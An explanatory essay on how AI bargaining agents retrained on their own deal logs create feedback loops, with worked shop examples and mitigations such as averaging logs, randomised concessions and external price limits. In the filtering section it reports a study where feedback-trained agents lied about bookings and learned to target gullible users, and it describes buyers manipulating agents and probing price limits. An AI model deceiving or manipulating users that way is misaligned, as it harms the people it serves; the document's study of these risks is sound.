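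One of their examples applies naturally to bargaining. An agent concedes in a share θ of its negotiations and holds firm in the rest. Conceding earns £50 − 20θ and holding firm earns £50 + 20θ. When the agent concedes often, holding firm might earn more because customers keep talking in the hope of a discount.

If the agent concedes a quarter of the time, conceding earns £45, holding firm earns £55, and the average is £52.50. A company looking at this log would conclude that the agent should concede less. Once retraining has stopped the agent from conceding at all, both replies would earn £50, and the company would see no reason in the log to change anything. Retraining has then cost the company £2.50 per negotiation, although no customer exploited the agent.

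Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if rewards and responses change gradually with the policy, and if training includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few situations and replies. The penalty the proof requires can be impractically large. For a problem with 100 possible states, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards and responses whose sensitivities to the policy are only 0.001, it is about 60 million. With a penalty that large, an agent that can earn at most 1 per turn would in effect ignore its earnings.

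Much smaller penalties worked in their simulation, in which a learning agent steered a character across a grid while other agents could overrule its moves. With a penalty of 1, retraining converged when the other agents adjusted gradually but not when they switched abruptly from one response to another.

Repeated retraining can also settle without the agent learning anything. In a small simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent started by choosing at random among four actions. Repeated retraining never changed this policy, because it was already stable. A method designed to look for the optimal policy did improve on it.

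### Buyers who respond slowly or not at all

The basic theory assumes that people respond to each version as if it were their first. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) lets the response also depend on people's earlier behaviour, which makes convergence harder to guarantee. When γ and β are equal, the guarantee requires ε to be below 1/2 instead of below 1.

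In the furniture shop, for example, buyers might keep some of last year's habits:

average z this year = 5 + 0.6 × (average z last year) + 0.6θ

The agent adds what buyers hid last year, so the two effects combine and this year's average is 5 plus 1.2 times last year's. The loop diverges, although it would have settled with a reaction of 0.6 and no habit. Waiting for buyers to settle down before each retraining would not help here, because they would eventually hide £1.50 more for every extra £1 the agent added, so each retraining would cause a larger change than the last.

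Some buyers may also learn about a new version sooner than others. Brown and colleagues show that retraining can still converge under the original condition when some groups respond to the current model and others to older ones. But groups that respond sooner can benefit in the meantime. They simulated three groups of loan applicants who were identical except for how quickly they reacted. The fastest group got 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, after which the difference disappeared.

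People who don't respond to the agent make the loop more stable. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data in which the model doesn't affect a share α. For retraining to settle down, ε then needs to be below γ / ((1 − α)β), which is easier to satisfy than the condition when everyone responds (α = 0).

In the diverging shop, buyers hide £1.20 more for each extra £1. If a quarter of the buyers are newcomers who always hide £10, the average amount hidden becomes 10 + 0.9θ and the loop settles at £100. The agent then treats a newcomer as £90 richer than they are, so newcomers pay more because of the other buyers' tactics. If half of the buyers were newcomers, the loop would settle at £25.

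### Estimating the feedback from past versions

No study seems to have measured how strongly people's behaviour responds to changes in a bargaining agent, so there is no realistic value to replace 0.5 or 1.2. In principle, a company could estimate this response from its own retraining history. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) analyses a rule of the same form as the budget example, with a fixed part that people would produce anyway plus a multiple of the last model.

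Two retrainings are enough to work out the multiple. The shop's agent moved from £0 to £10 in the first retraining and from £10 to £15 in the second. The second change was half as large as the first, so the multiple is 0.5 and the stable point is 10 / (1 − 0.5), or £20. In the diverging shop, the changes were £10 and £12, so the multiple is 1.2, a clear sign that repeated retraining won't settle down.

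However, the method is sensitive to outside changes. Suppose a recession makes buyers hide £3 more between the two retrainings, regardless of what the agent does. The second retraining then gives £18 instead of £15, the multiple appears to be 0.8, and the predicted stable point is £50. Hardt notes that the calculation fails if the fixed part or the strength of the response changes over time.

Even if nothing else changes, sampling error keeps the agent from settling exactly when each retraining uses the same number of records, as Kabra and Patel show. If the amount buyers hide has a standard deviation of £30 and the shop surveys 100 buyers each time, the agent keeps moving around £20, with a typical error of about £3.50. If the multiple were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the agent would typically be about £7 from its stable point. A company could easily mistake such movements for a change in its customers.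 *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) deals with how this uncertainty carries over from one round to the next, and also covers language models that learn from data their own deployment has shaped.

Outside changes can also move the stable point. If a competitor cuts its prices every few months, each retraining moves the agent toward where the stable point used to be. In a credit-scoring simulation, Lee and Zrnic found that a large unresponsive share of the data helped when that share stayed the same over time, and hurt when it changed at random.

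Hardt also shows that retraining can converge even when feedback is strong. Adding the penalty ½δθ² for large values of θ divides each new θ by 1 + δ, so retraining converges whenever the multiple is smaller than 1 + δ in absolute value. With δ = 0.5, the diverging shop would settle at about £33. But buyers would then be hiding £50 on average, so the agent would still be consistently wrong.

Hardt concludes that retraining tends to recover the fixed part of people's behaviour, but not its size. This is enough for a video site that only has to rank videos by quality. But a bargaining agent also needs the size, because adding £33 instead of £10 to an honest buyer's budget can lose the sale.

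### How well the theory fits bargaining

#### Sudden responses

The convergence theorem requires a small change in the agent to cause only a small change in people's behaviour. Customers may well respond more abruptly. A buyer with an outside offer of £850 stays if the agent's price is £849 and leaves if it is £851, although in a large population buyers' limits vary, which would smooth out these jumps. But a widely shared post about a trick that works can change thousands of customers' behaviour in a week, even after an update that barely altered the agent.

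In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) note that such jumps are common wherever people act on a threshold, and that a stable model may then not exist. When responses are gradual but strong, a stable model exists, but other researchers have proved that finding one is computationally hard in general.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, also considers the usual assumptions hard to verify and points out that they can fail when the other side plays its best response. This is a particular concern when negotiating with a large supplier's purchasing software, which may be designed to do that.

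#### Language models

A language model's loss is not convex in its weights. Many different settings of the weights can do about equally well, so two fine-tuning runs on the same log may produce agents that behave differently in situations the log doesn't cover. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether retraining a language model converges, even if customers hardly react.

One way around this is to consider the model's outputs instead of its weights. Hardt shows that with unlimited data and perfect training, a language model trained to imitate reproduces the mix of replies in its training data. An agent that imitates its own complete log would therefore keep giving the same mix of replies in each situation, though customers could change which situations come up.

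If human staff wrote a tenth of the replies in each log, the agent would gradually become more like them. The difference would shrink by 10% with each retraining, so about a third of it would remain after ten rounds.

Selecting the good deals changes this, because a small preference grows with each round. Suppose the agent gives a discount half of the time, 90% of the discounted offers and 60% of the others end in a sale, and customers never change their behaviour. If each retraining teaches the agent to imitate only the negotiations that ended in a sale, the share of offers with a discount rises to 60% after one retraining, 69% after two and 98% after ten.

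If the company instead weights each sale by its profit, with £100 for a discounted sale and £200 for a full-price one, the share falls to 43% after one retraining and 5% after ten. With the same customers, one loop settles on a very soft agent and the other on a very hard one. Neither outcome is caused by people learning to exploit the agent.

#### Memory and anticipation

People remember earlier negotiations. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on evaluating conversational AI, has users respond to the history of a conversation and notes that they may also adapt from one conversation to the next. In experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people who had changed their behaviour while training an AI continued to behave differently after the training ended. A hard agent could leave customers more suspicious of the softer one that replaced it, so the same version might produce different data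 depending on which version came before it.

Some counterparties also think ahead. A supplier may refuse a good price now to get a better one from next year's retrained agent (the ratchet effect). A distribution map that depends only on the current agent leaves this out.

#### Partial logs

The basic theorem assumes that the company sees all the data its model produces and can calculate how any other model would have performed on that data. In the budget example, this required a survey.

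When an agent makes decisions, its log also lacks people's replies to the actions it didn't take, so Mandal and colleagues treat each retraining as offline reinforcement learning. Their guarantee for limited data holds only if the deployed agent has at least occasionally tried everything the best policy would do. An agent that always grants a hardship discount fails this condition if the best policy would refuse some requests.

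A lack of experience can also make an agent look more stable than it is. Mandal (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. Global stability means that no other policy would do better against people as they now behave. Local stability weights each possible improvement by how often the agent reaches the situations it affects. An agent that always closes or loses the deal by the second round could be locally stable even if its third-round replies were terrible. It might not be globally stable, because a different policy might reach the third round often and do well there.

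Mandal proves that a company can always reach local stability on average by mixing several policies, no matter how people respond, but global stability may be impossible even with a mixture.

### Cycles and sudden switches

When the conditions for convergence fail, the agent may bargain harder and harder without limit, as in the diverging shop, or it may cycle between the same policies. In a minimal example by Perdomo and colleagues, the right prediction is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, because every version is wrong as soon as the company deploys it.

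The hardship discount could produce the same pattern. In the sofa example, the shop made £100 on a discounted sale and £200 on a full-price one. Of the 300 buyers who pleaded hardship, 200 were bluffing, so refusing all 300 earned more. If the next version refuses and only 20 of the 200 still bluff, one sixth of the pleas will be bluffs, and granting them will look better.

If the shop can find out afterwards who was bluffing, each retraining reverses the last one. Its profit alternates between £30,000 in quarters when it grants the discount and £40,000 in quarters when it refuses. If it can't find out, it might stay with either policy for years and then switch because of a small change in how developers select the training data.

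The switches are abrupt because profit is linear in the share of pleas that the agent grants. For nearly every log, the best choice is therefore an extreme, either granting all pleas or granting none, as in the example that jumps between 1 and −1.

Granting some of the requests at random could stop the cycle. Suppose the number of bluffers rises steadily from 20 when the agent never grants the discount to 200 when it always does. If it grants 44% of requests, 100 people bluff. Half of the requests are bluffs, and granting and refusing earn the same, so the log shows no gain from changing the policy. The shop earns £40,000 a quarter, compared with an average of £35,000 in the cycle.

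The stable agent could still earn more. If it granted 22% of the requests, it would attract only 60 bluffers and earn about £40,900. It is too soft here but was too hard in the budget example, so the direction of the error depends on the case.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), an earlier paper by Farina and Perdomo, proves that randomising over past versions can produce stability on average no matter how people respond. Their later paper achieves this with far fewer deployments. The number of deployments still grows in proportion to the number of model parameters, which is fine for a single discount rate but impractical for a language model with billions of weights. Both results also rely on convex losses.

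Another problem is that the theory assumes people respond to the particular version they meet, whereas shop customers who compare notes would respond to the odds, and might resent them. At 44%, the agent would turn away more than half of the buyers who really can't pay the full price and give 44 bluffers a discount.

### Losing the honest buyers

The theory also tends to assume that the same people keep taking part, even as their behaviour changes. Real customers can leave, and those who bargain in good faith may have the most reason to, because a suspicious agent mistakes them for exploiters and offers them worse terms.

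In the earlier shop example, half of the buyers state their true budget and the other half hide £20 + θ. Retraining raises the amount the agent adds to stated budgets from £0 to £10 and then to £15, approaching £20. But suppose the honest buyers give up once the agent adds £15 to their budgets. The next log contains only the other half, who hide £35, so the following versions add £35, £55 and £75.

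The buyers who stayed still respond to the agent as they did before. But the honest buyers who left had been holding down the average, and without them retraining has no stable point. The agent is always £20 behind the remaining buyers, so retraining on each new log makes it bargain harder. This escalation would eventually have to stop, because buyers can't claim a budget below zero.

This is only an illustration, and no published study seems to have tested whether it happens. It would be hard to spot from the log alone, because the people who remain really are hiding more money each time, so each increase would look justified.

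## Ways to retrain that weaken the loop

A company can weaken the loop by changing what its agent does while collecting data, which records the next version learns from, or which decisions the model makes. No study seems to have tried any of these methods on an agent that repeatedly retrains on its bargaining with people. The table shows the closest test of each method.

| Method | Part of the loop it changes | Most realistic test so far |
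|---|---|---|
| Training on several past logs | Retraining | Toy environments and benchmark simulations |
| Randomising some concessions | Deployment, to make the log more informative | A health-coaching agent with real users |
| Committing to a policy | People's response | Toy environments |
| Price limits outside the model | Deployment | Language models bargaining with simulated buyers |
| Removing suspected manipulation | Retraining | Messages from real users of a chatbot that doesn't bargain |
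| Labels from experts | Retraining | Bargaining with 101 people, but with a model as the "expert" |

### Training on several past logs

An agent that learns only from its latest log can overreact to an unusual quarter. Adding older logs makes the training data steadier and may include deals with honest buyers who have since left.

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, designed a method for cases where people adjust to an agent gradually. For a company that retrains every three months, it would work like this:

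1. Deploy the current version and leave it unchanged for three months.
2. Keep a separate log for each month.
3. Build the training set from all three logs, taking more records from the later months. In the main experiments, each round supplied 1.1 times as many records as the one before, which gives shares of about 30%, 33% and 37%.
4. Find the policy with the highest estimated reward, minus a penalty for concentrating on a few situations and replies. The calculation reweights each record by how often the new policy would reach that situation and give that reply, compared with the old one.
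5. Deploy the new policy and start again with empty logs.

The three logs come from the same version of the agent, so they cover the period in which people get used to it. If people's habits change slowly, the first month's records are still useful, and only 37% of the data has to come from the last month.

Rank and colleagues compared this mixed method with retraining after every round, and with waiting three rounds but using only the last log. They used a version of the grid simulation by Mandal and colleagues, with slower responses. The mixed method settled fastest, even though it retrained a third as often as the method that retrained every round. However, they measured how quickly each policy approached the point where its own run ended, which doesn't show how much reward it earned there.

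Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that averaging the logs from the last two versions can make retraining converge in some cases where using only the latest log would fail. The gain is modest, since their measure of feedback still has to stay below about 1.155 instead of 1. Averaging more than two logs has not given a better guarantee so far.

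The furniture shop, whose agent adds back what buyers hide from their stated budgets, shows where averaging helps. Suppose buyers hide £44 minus £1.20 for every £1 the agent adds. The stable point is £20, but an agent that starts at £15 swings further away from it each time:

| Training data | Start | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest log only | £15 | £26 | £12.80 | £28.64 | £9.63 | £32.44 |
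| Average of the last two logs | £15 | £26 | £19.40 | £16.76 | £22.30 | £20.56 |

Averaging works here because one log is too high when the other is too low. If buyers instead hide £1.20 more for every extra £1, both logs push the agent the same way. Averaging then slows the growth from 20% per retraining to about 13%, but doesn't stop it. (Khorsandi and colleagues measure sensitivity differently, so their 1.155 isn't comparable with the £1.20.)

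Waiting also gives people more time to use a trick they have found, and old records can hide its spread. A company can block known tricks immediately, outside the model, and use the slower retraining schedule for everything else.

### Randomising some concessions

In the sofa example, the agent always granted the hardship discount, so the log contained no data on what refusing it would have earned. If the agent had refused 30 of the 300 pleas at random, about 20 of those buyers would have paid full price. The refusals would have earned £133 each on average, compared with £100 for granting the discount.

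Refusing is the better policy if more than half of the buyers would pay full price, and thirty refusals are barely enough to tell whether that is true. A result of 20 out of 30 is consistent with a true share from about 50% to 84%. With 100 refusals and the same proportion paying, the range would narrow to 57% to 76%.

The experiment can pay for itself, since these 30 refusals would earn £4,000, which is £1,000 more than 30 discounts would. But if only a fifth of the buyers were bluffing, the refusals would lose the company £1,800. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies this trade-off for recommendation systems. Trying a wider range of actions makes the log more useful for judging future policies, but it also exposes real users to worse actions.

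The company also needs to record the probability of each choice. This is hard if a language model makes the choice, because many wordings can express the same refusal. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that adding up the probabilities of all of them is intractable. It is easier to have a small program decide whether to concede and record the probability, then let the model write the message.

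Kong and colleagues draw FishBargain's prices at random from a known distribution, so a log that also stored the bounds could be used to measure how buyers respond to slightly higher or lower offers. They don't describe this use.

The nearest test with real users is *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025). The researchers had to estimate the agent's choice probabilities from the log afterwards. They evaluated individual turns and did not claim an unbiased estimate of how a new policy would perform over a whole course of coaching.

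Randomised data can also help correct a much larger ordinary log. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies this combination. Standard methods assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome. That assumption fails if, for example, staff take over the most difficult customers without recording it.

A few random refusals show how today's customers respond to an occasional refusal, but not what would happen if the agent always refused and everyone knew it. To learn that, the company would have to give randomly chosen regions or groups of suppliers a version that always refuses for several months. Randomised experiments remain the standard for decisions about conversational AI, according to *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026).

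Randomising is also unfair to individuals. Two buyers in the same hardship may ask for the same discount, but only one may get it. The company can reduce the harm by randomising the size of the discount, for example £80 or £100 off, rather than whether to give one. This costs honest buyers less, but the company also learns less about who would have paid full price. The draw should be made once per customer rather than once per conversation, or anyone who gets the worse offer can open a new chat and try again.

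### Committing to a policy

Ordinary retraining fits the agent to people's last response. A company could instead choose the policy that will do best once people have responded to it, and then keep that policy. In the version of the furniture shop where haggling takes effort, this means adding £16 to stated budgets, even though retraining on each new log would add more.

To find that £16, the company has to forecast how buyers will react. In the example, they hide 50p more for every extra £1 the agent adds. The table shows what happens if the company commits to a figure based on a wrong forecast.

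| Forecast of what buyers hide per extra £1 | Agent adds | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40p | £14.44 | 38.3 |
| 50p (correct) | £16 | 38.0 |
| 60p | £17.50 | 38.3 |
| 80p | £10 | 42.5 |
| No forecast, ordinary retraining | £20 | 40.0 |

A small error does little harm, but the 80p forecast leaves the company worse off than if it had kept retraining. The company could easily make that mistake, because a recession between two retrainings can make a reaction of 50p look like 80p.

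A company can steer retraining towards the best policy, but it needs similar information to do so. Kabra and Patel show that, for a model with a single adjustable number, penalising large values of that number can make repeated retraining end at the optimum. But to set the right penalty, the company has to know how the model changes both the average and the spread of the data.

The algorithm in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* searches directly for the best policy. The researchers tested it on a problem with five situations and four actions, where they could calculate how well each policy would do after the environment responded to it. A company could learn this only by deploying the policy. Even with a complete description of how people respond, computing the best policy to commit to is intractable in general, according to earlier work cited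 by Rank and colleagues.

Few firms can forecast well enough for this. A narrower commitment, which requires much less forecasting, is to promise not to use a customer's past deals to set that customer's next price. In the two-year camera example, the seller made $120 with an agent that never changed its price and $10 with one that learned from a strategic buyer.

Such a promise is tempting to break, because once the buyer has paid $260, the company knows it could probably ask for more. A large supplier can insist on having the promise in its contract, but shoppers would have to take the company's word for it.

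### Keeping price limits outside the model

A separate program can check every offer against a limit before the agent sends it, or choose the price itself and leave only the wording to the model. Retraining the model then can't remove the limit, whatever the log contains.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* uses a formula to set a freight broker's offers to carriers:

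offer = minimum + (round / total rounds)^(1/β) × (target − minimum)

Here β is 3 divided by the gap between the target and the minimum, measured as a percentage of the minimum. Halfway through the negotiation, the broker has conceded 79% of the way to its target if the gap is 1%, but only 10% if the gap is 10%. Nothing the carrier writes affects this schedule, so the formula is also a form of commitment. In 3,375 simulated negotiations, a broker using the formula reached about as many agreements and saved about as much money as a language model that chose its own prices.

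*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a checking program on a seller agent based on GPT-5.4-mini. The seller's minimum price was 90, and 50 simulated buyers with a maximum of 120 tried to manipulate it. Without the checks, the agent reached a deal in 94% of negotiations but broke at least one rule in 88%. With them, it reached a deal in 96% and broke no rules.

#### Probing the limit

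An agent can still reveal its limit during a negotiation. In one test item from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent selling a used Honda for $15,000 has instructions that include the owner's $12,000 minimum, and the buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), if an agent reveals its limit, the scripted opponent offers exactly that amount and refuses to change the offer. Keeping the limit out of the model's instructions prevents the model from stating it.

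But the checking program can also reveal the lowest permitted price. When an agent offers less than 90 in Shi's system, the program changes the offer to exactly 90. A buyer who pushes hard enough can therefore get that price and tell others about it. Repeating the agent's previous offer instead would reveal less.

People can also find a limit by trial and error. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran simulated online shops for a year and bought stock from suppliers whose prices followed fixed rules. Across 8,647 repeat purchases, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting better prices as the year went on. But Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, made by Alibaba, which also made the benchmark, bargained prices down over repeated orders. Human shoppers can pool what they find, as Nibble's users did in Quiroz-Gutierrez's report when they compared their lowest mattress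 prices.

A limit is useful even if customers discover it. A customer who learns that a £940 mattress can go for £862 may cost the shop £78, but can't get it for £1. If too many customers reach the limit, the company can raise it or cap the total discounts for the week.

#### What a price limit leaves uncovered

People can also push for concessions that the limit doesn't cover. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper an AI manager to keep it from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, probably because it was the same underlying model as the shopkeeper. Making the shopkeeper check prices before quoting them and showing it what each item had cost helped more than adding the manager.

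Shi and colleagues also had their system propose new rules after failures, starting from a seller with deliberately weak instructions. With only the fixed limits, a version based on Alibaba's Qwen-plus broke a rule in 57% of its negotiations with manipulative buyers. Three of the 26 proposed rules passed testing, all of them about privacy, and they reduced the rate to 31% without blocking any honest buyers. Adding one rule from each of the 26 families, including those that had failed, lowered the rate of broken rules only to 29% and wrongly blocked the agent in 13% of negotiations with honest buyers.

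The loop can also return through the limits. *Anchor-and-Resume* suggests that companies could tune its formula on past settlements. The system in *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) sets a buying agent's price caps from an estimate of what sellers will accept. If sellers learn to refuse more offers, the estimate and the cap both rise.

A floor on the seller's price also doesn't protect customers if the agent starts bargaining harder. To protect them, the company would need other limits, such as a maximum opening price or a list of discounts the agent has to grant.

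### Removing suspected manipulation from the log

Before training the next version, developers can filter out conversations that seem to contain an override or an invented story. An agent trained by imitation then won't copy the concessions in those conversations, and one trained to maximize profit won't learn from them to distrust similar requests.

Most of the evidence comes from chatbots that don't bargain. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a model to recognise offensive messages from labels supplied by users. In one test, half of the simulated users were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, which raised the model's error rate from 4% to 31%. Removing messages that looked suspicious on their own cut the rate to 19%, and judging each message partly by the user's other messages cut it to 12%.

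Only 54% of the messages the filter removed were bad data. It also failed against trolls who sent subtly offensive messages and labelled them all as safe. The error rate for this group was 21% without the filter and 28% with it. A deal log is closer to this case, because buyers who invent a hardship don't label their messages as lies.

Ju and colleagues also tested the filters on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. Human reviewers rated 31% of users' messages as poor quality, and bad messages were again easier to detect when the filters used each user's whole record. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the report on the chatbot, says the developers planned to use this kind of filter for continual learning.

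Coordinated users are harder to catch because their messages agree with one another. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) had several users rate each message and estimated which kinds of rater to trust. This recovered the right labels even when most users were trolls, as long as the trolls behaved consistently. But a haggling conversation has only one customer, so a company would need to pay reviewers to rate its messages.

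Companies may also want to filter out conversations in which their own agent misled people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used a second language model to do this while training agents on feedback from simulated users. The filter often helped, but it could also make the agent's manipulation subtler. One booking assistant stopped lying about having made a booking and learned to talk users out of wanting one. Without the filter, agents learned to target gullible users even when only 2% of users were gullible.

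For bargaining, the most serious objection to filters is that they may discard honest hardship cases. All 300 pleas for the sofa discount look alike, so a filter that removes the dishonest ones also removes the 100 honest ones, and the next version of the agent has no examples of how to treat a buyer who can't pay full price.

One way to weaken the loop is to reduce the influence of suspicious records without deleting them. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) developed a retraining method that limits how much unusual records can change the result, described in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that it approaches a stable policy, with a bound on the error that grows with the square root of the share of records that are corrupted. Cutting that share from 4% to 1% would therefore halve the bound. They tested the method only in simulation, and it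 requires the agent to try every action at least occasionally.

This protects against records that look extreme, such as the one-dollar Tahoe. It would do little about the Trax, whose 7% discount looks ordinary. Using the other party's history could help with suppliers who make the same plea at every renewal, but a first-time sofa buyer has no history.

Deleting a conversation also doesn't teach the agent what it should have done. If it gave $15 off six times for the same scratch, the next version may do so again unless someone adds an example of the right response.

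### Asking experts to label unfamiliar dialogues

Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, ask for such examples only where the existing data are thin. They used the task of dividing books, hats and balls, with a learning agent called Alice and a simulated partner called Bob. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Alice negotiates with Bob and learns from her scores.
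2. Bob's model estimates how likely each of Alice's moves was. The least likely move determines how unfamiliar the whole dialogue is.
3. An expert takes over Bob's side in the most unfamiliar dialogues and finishes the negotiation with Alice.
4. The researchers add these dialogues to the training data and retrain Bob.

If Alice keeps repeating an unfair demand, the expert can refuse it or end the conversation. Bob learns to do the same, so Alice no longer gains points by badgering him. Simulated partners trained only on ordinary logs tend to give in.

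The "expert" was a model, not a person, and was trained on a larger and more varied set of human dialogues than Bob had started with. The 101 people in the study only negotiated with the finished agents and rated them. Against these people, the agent trained with the new method did better for itself than one that alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, and it made fewer wasteful deals than one trained only for its own score. Even the simulated expert scored fewer points than the people it faced, so better labels did not produce a strong negotiator.

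Kwon and colleagues estimate that a human would need less than a minute per label, so 50 people could produce 500 labels in ten minutes. But their agents chose from five moves, such as proposing a split or disagreeing. Reading an hour-long argument about a discount would take longer, and the reviewer might need to know which reasons for a discount the owner accepts.

Choosing conversations for review because they are unfamiliar can also miss exploits. A new trick stands out at first, but after a few hundred customers have used it, the model may treat it as normal. In a related result, Kwon and colleagues found that as Bob got used to Alice's moves, the expert intervened less often and some of Bob's improvement faded. A company could also send reviewers a random sample of familiar conversations, especially ones that ended in large discounts.

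Reviewers can still be wrong about what customers would do. A salesperson may be confident that a buyer is bluffing and label a refusal as the right reply, when the buyer would have left. Random refusals can test that judgement, at least for common requests. For rare requests, there may be too few cases to learn much from, so the company has to rely on the reviewer.
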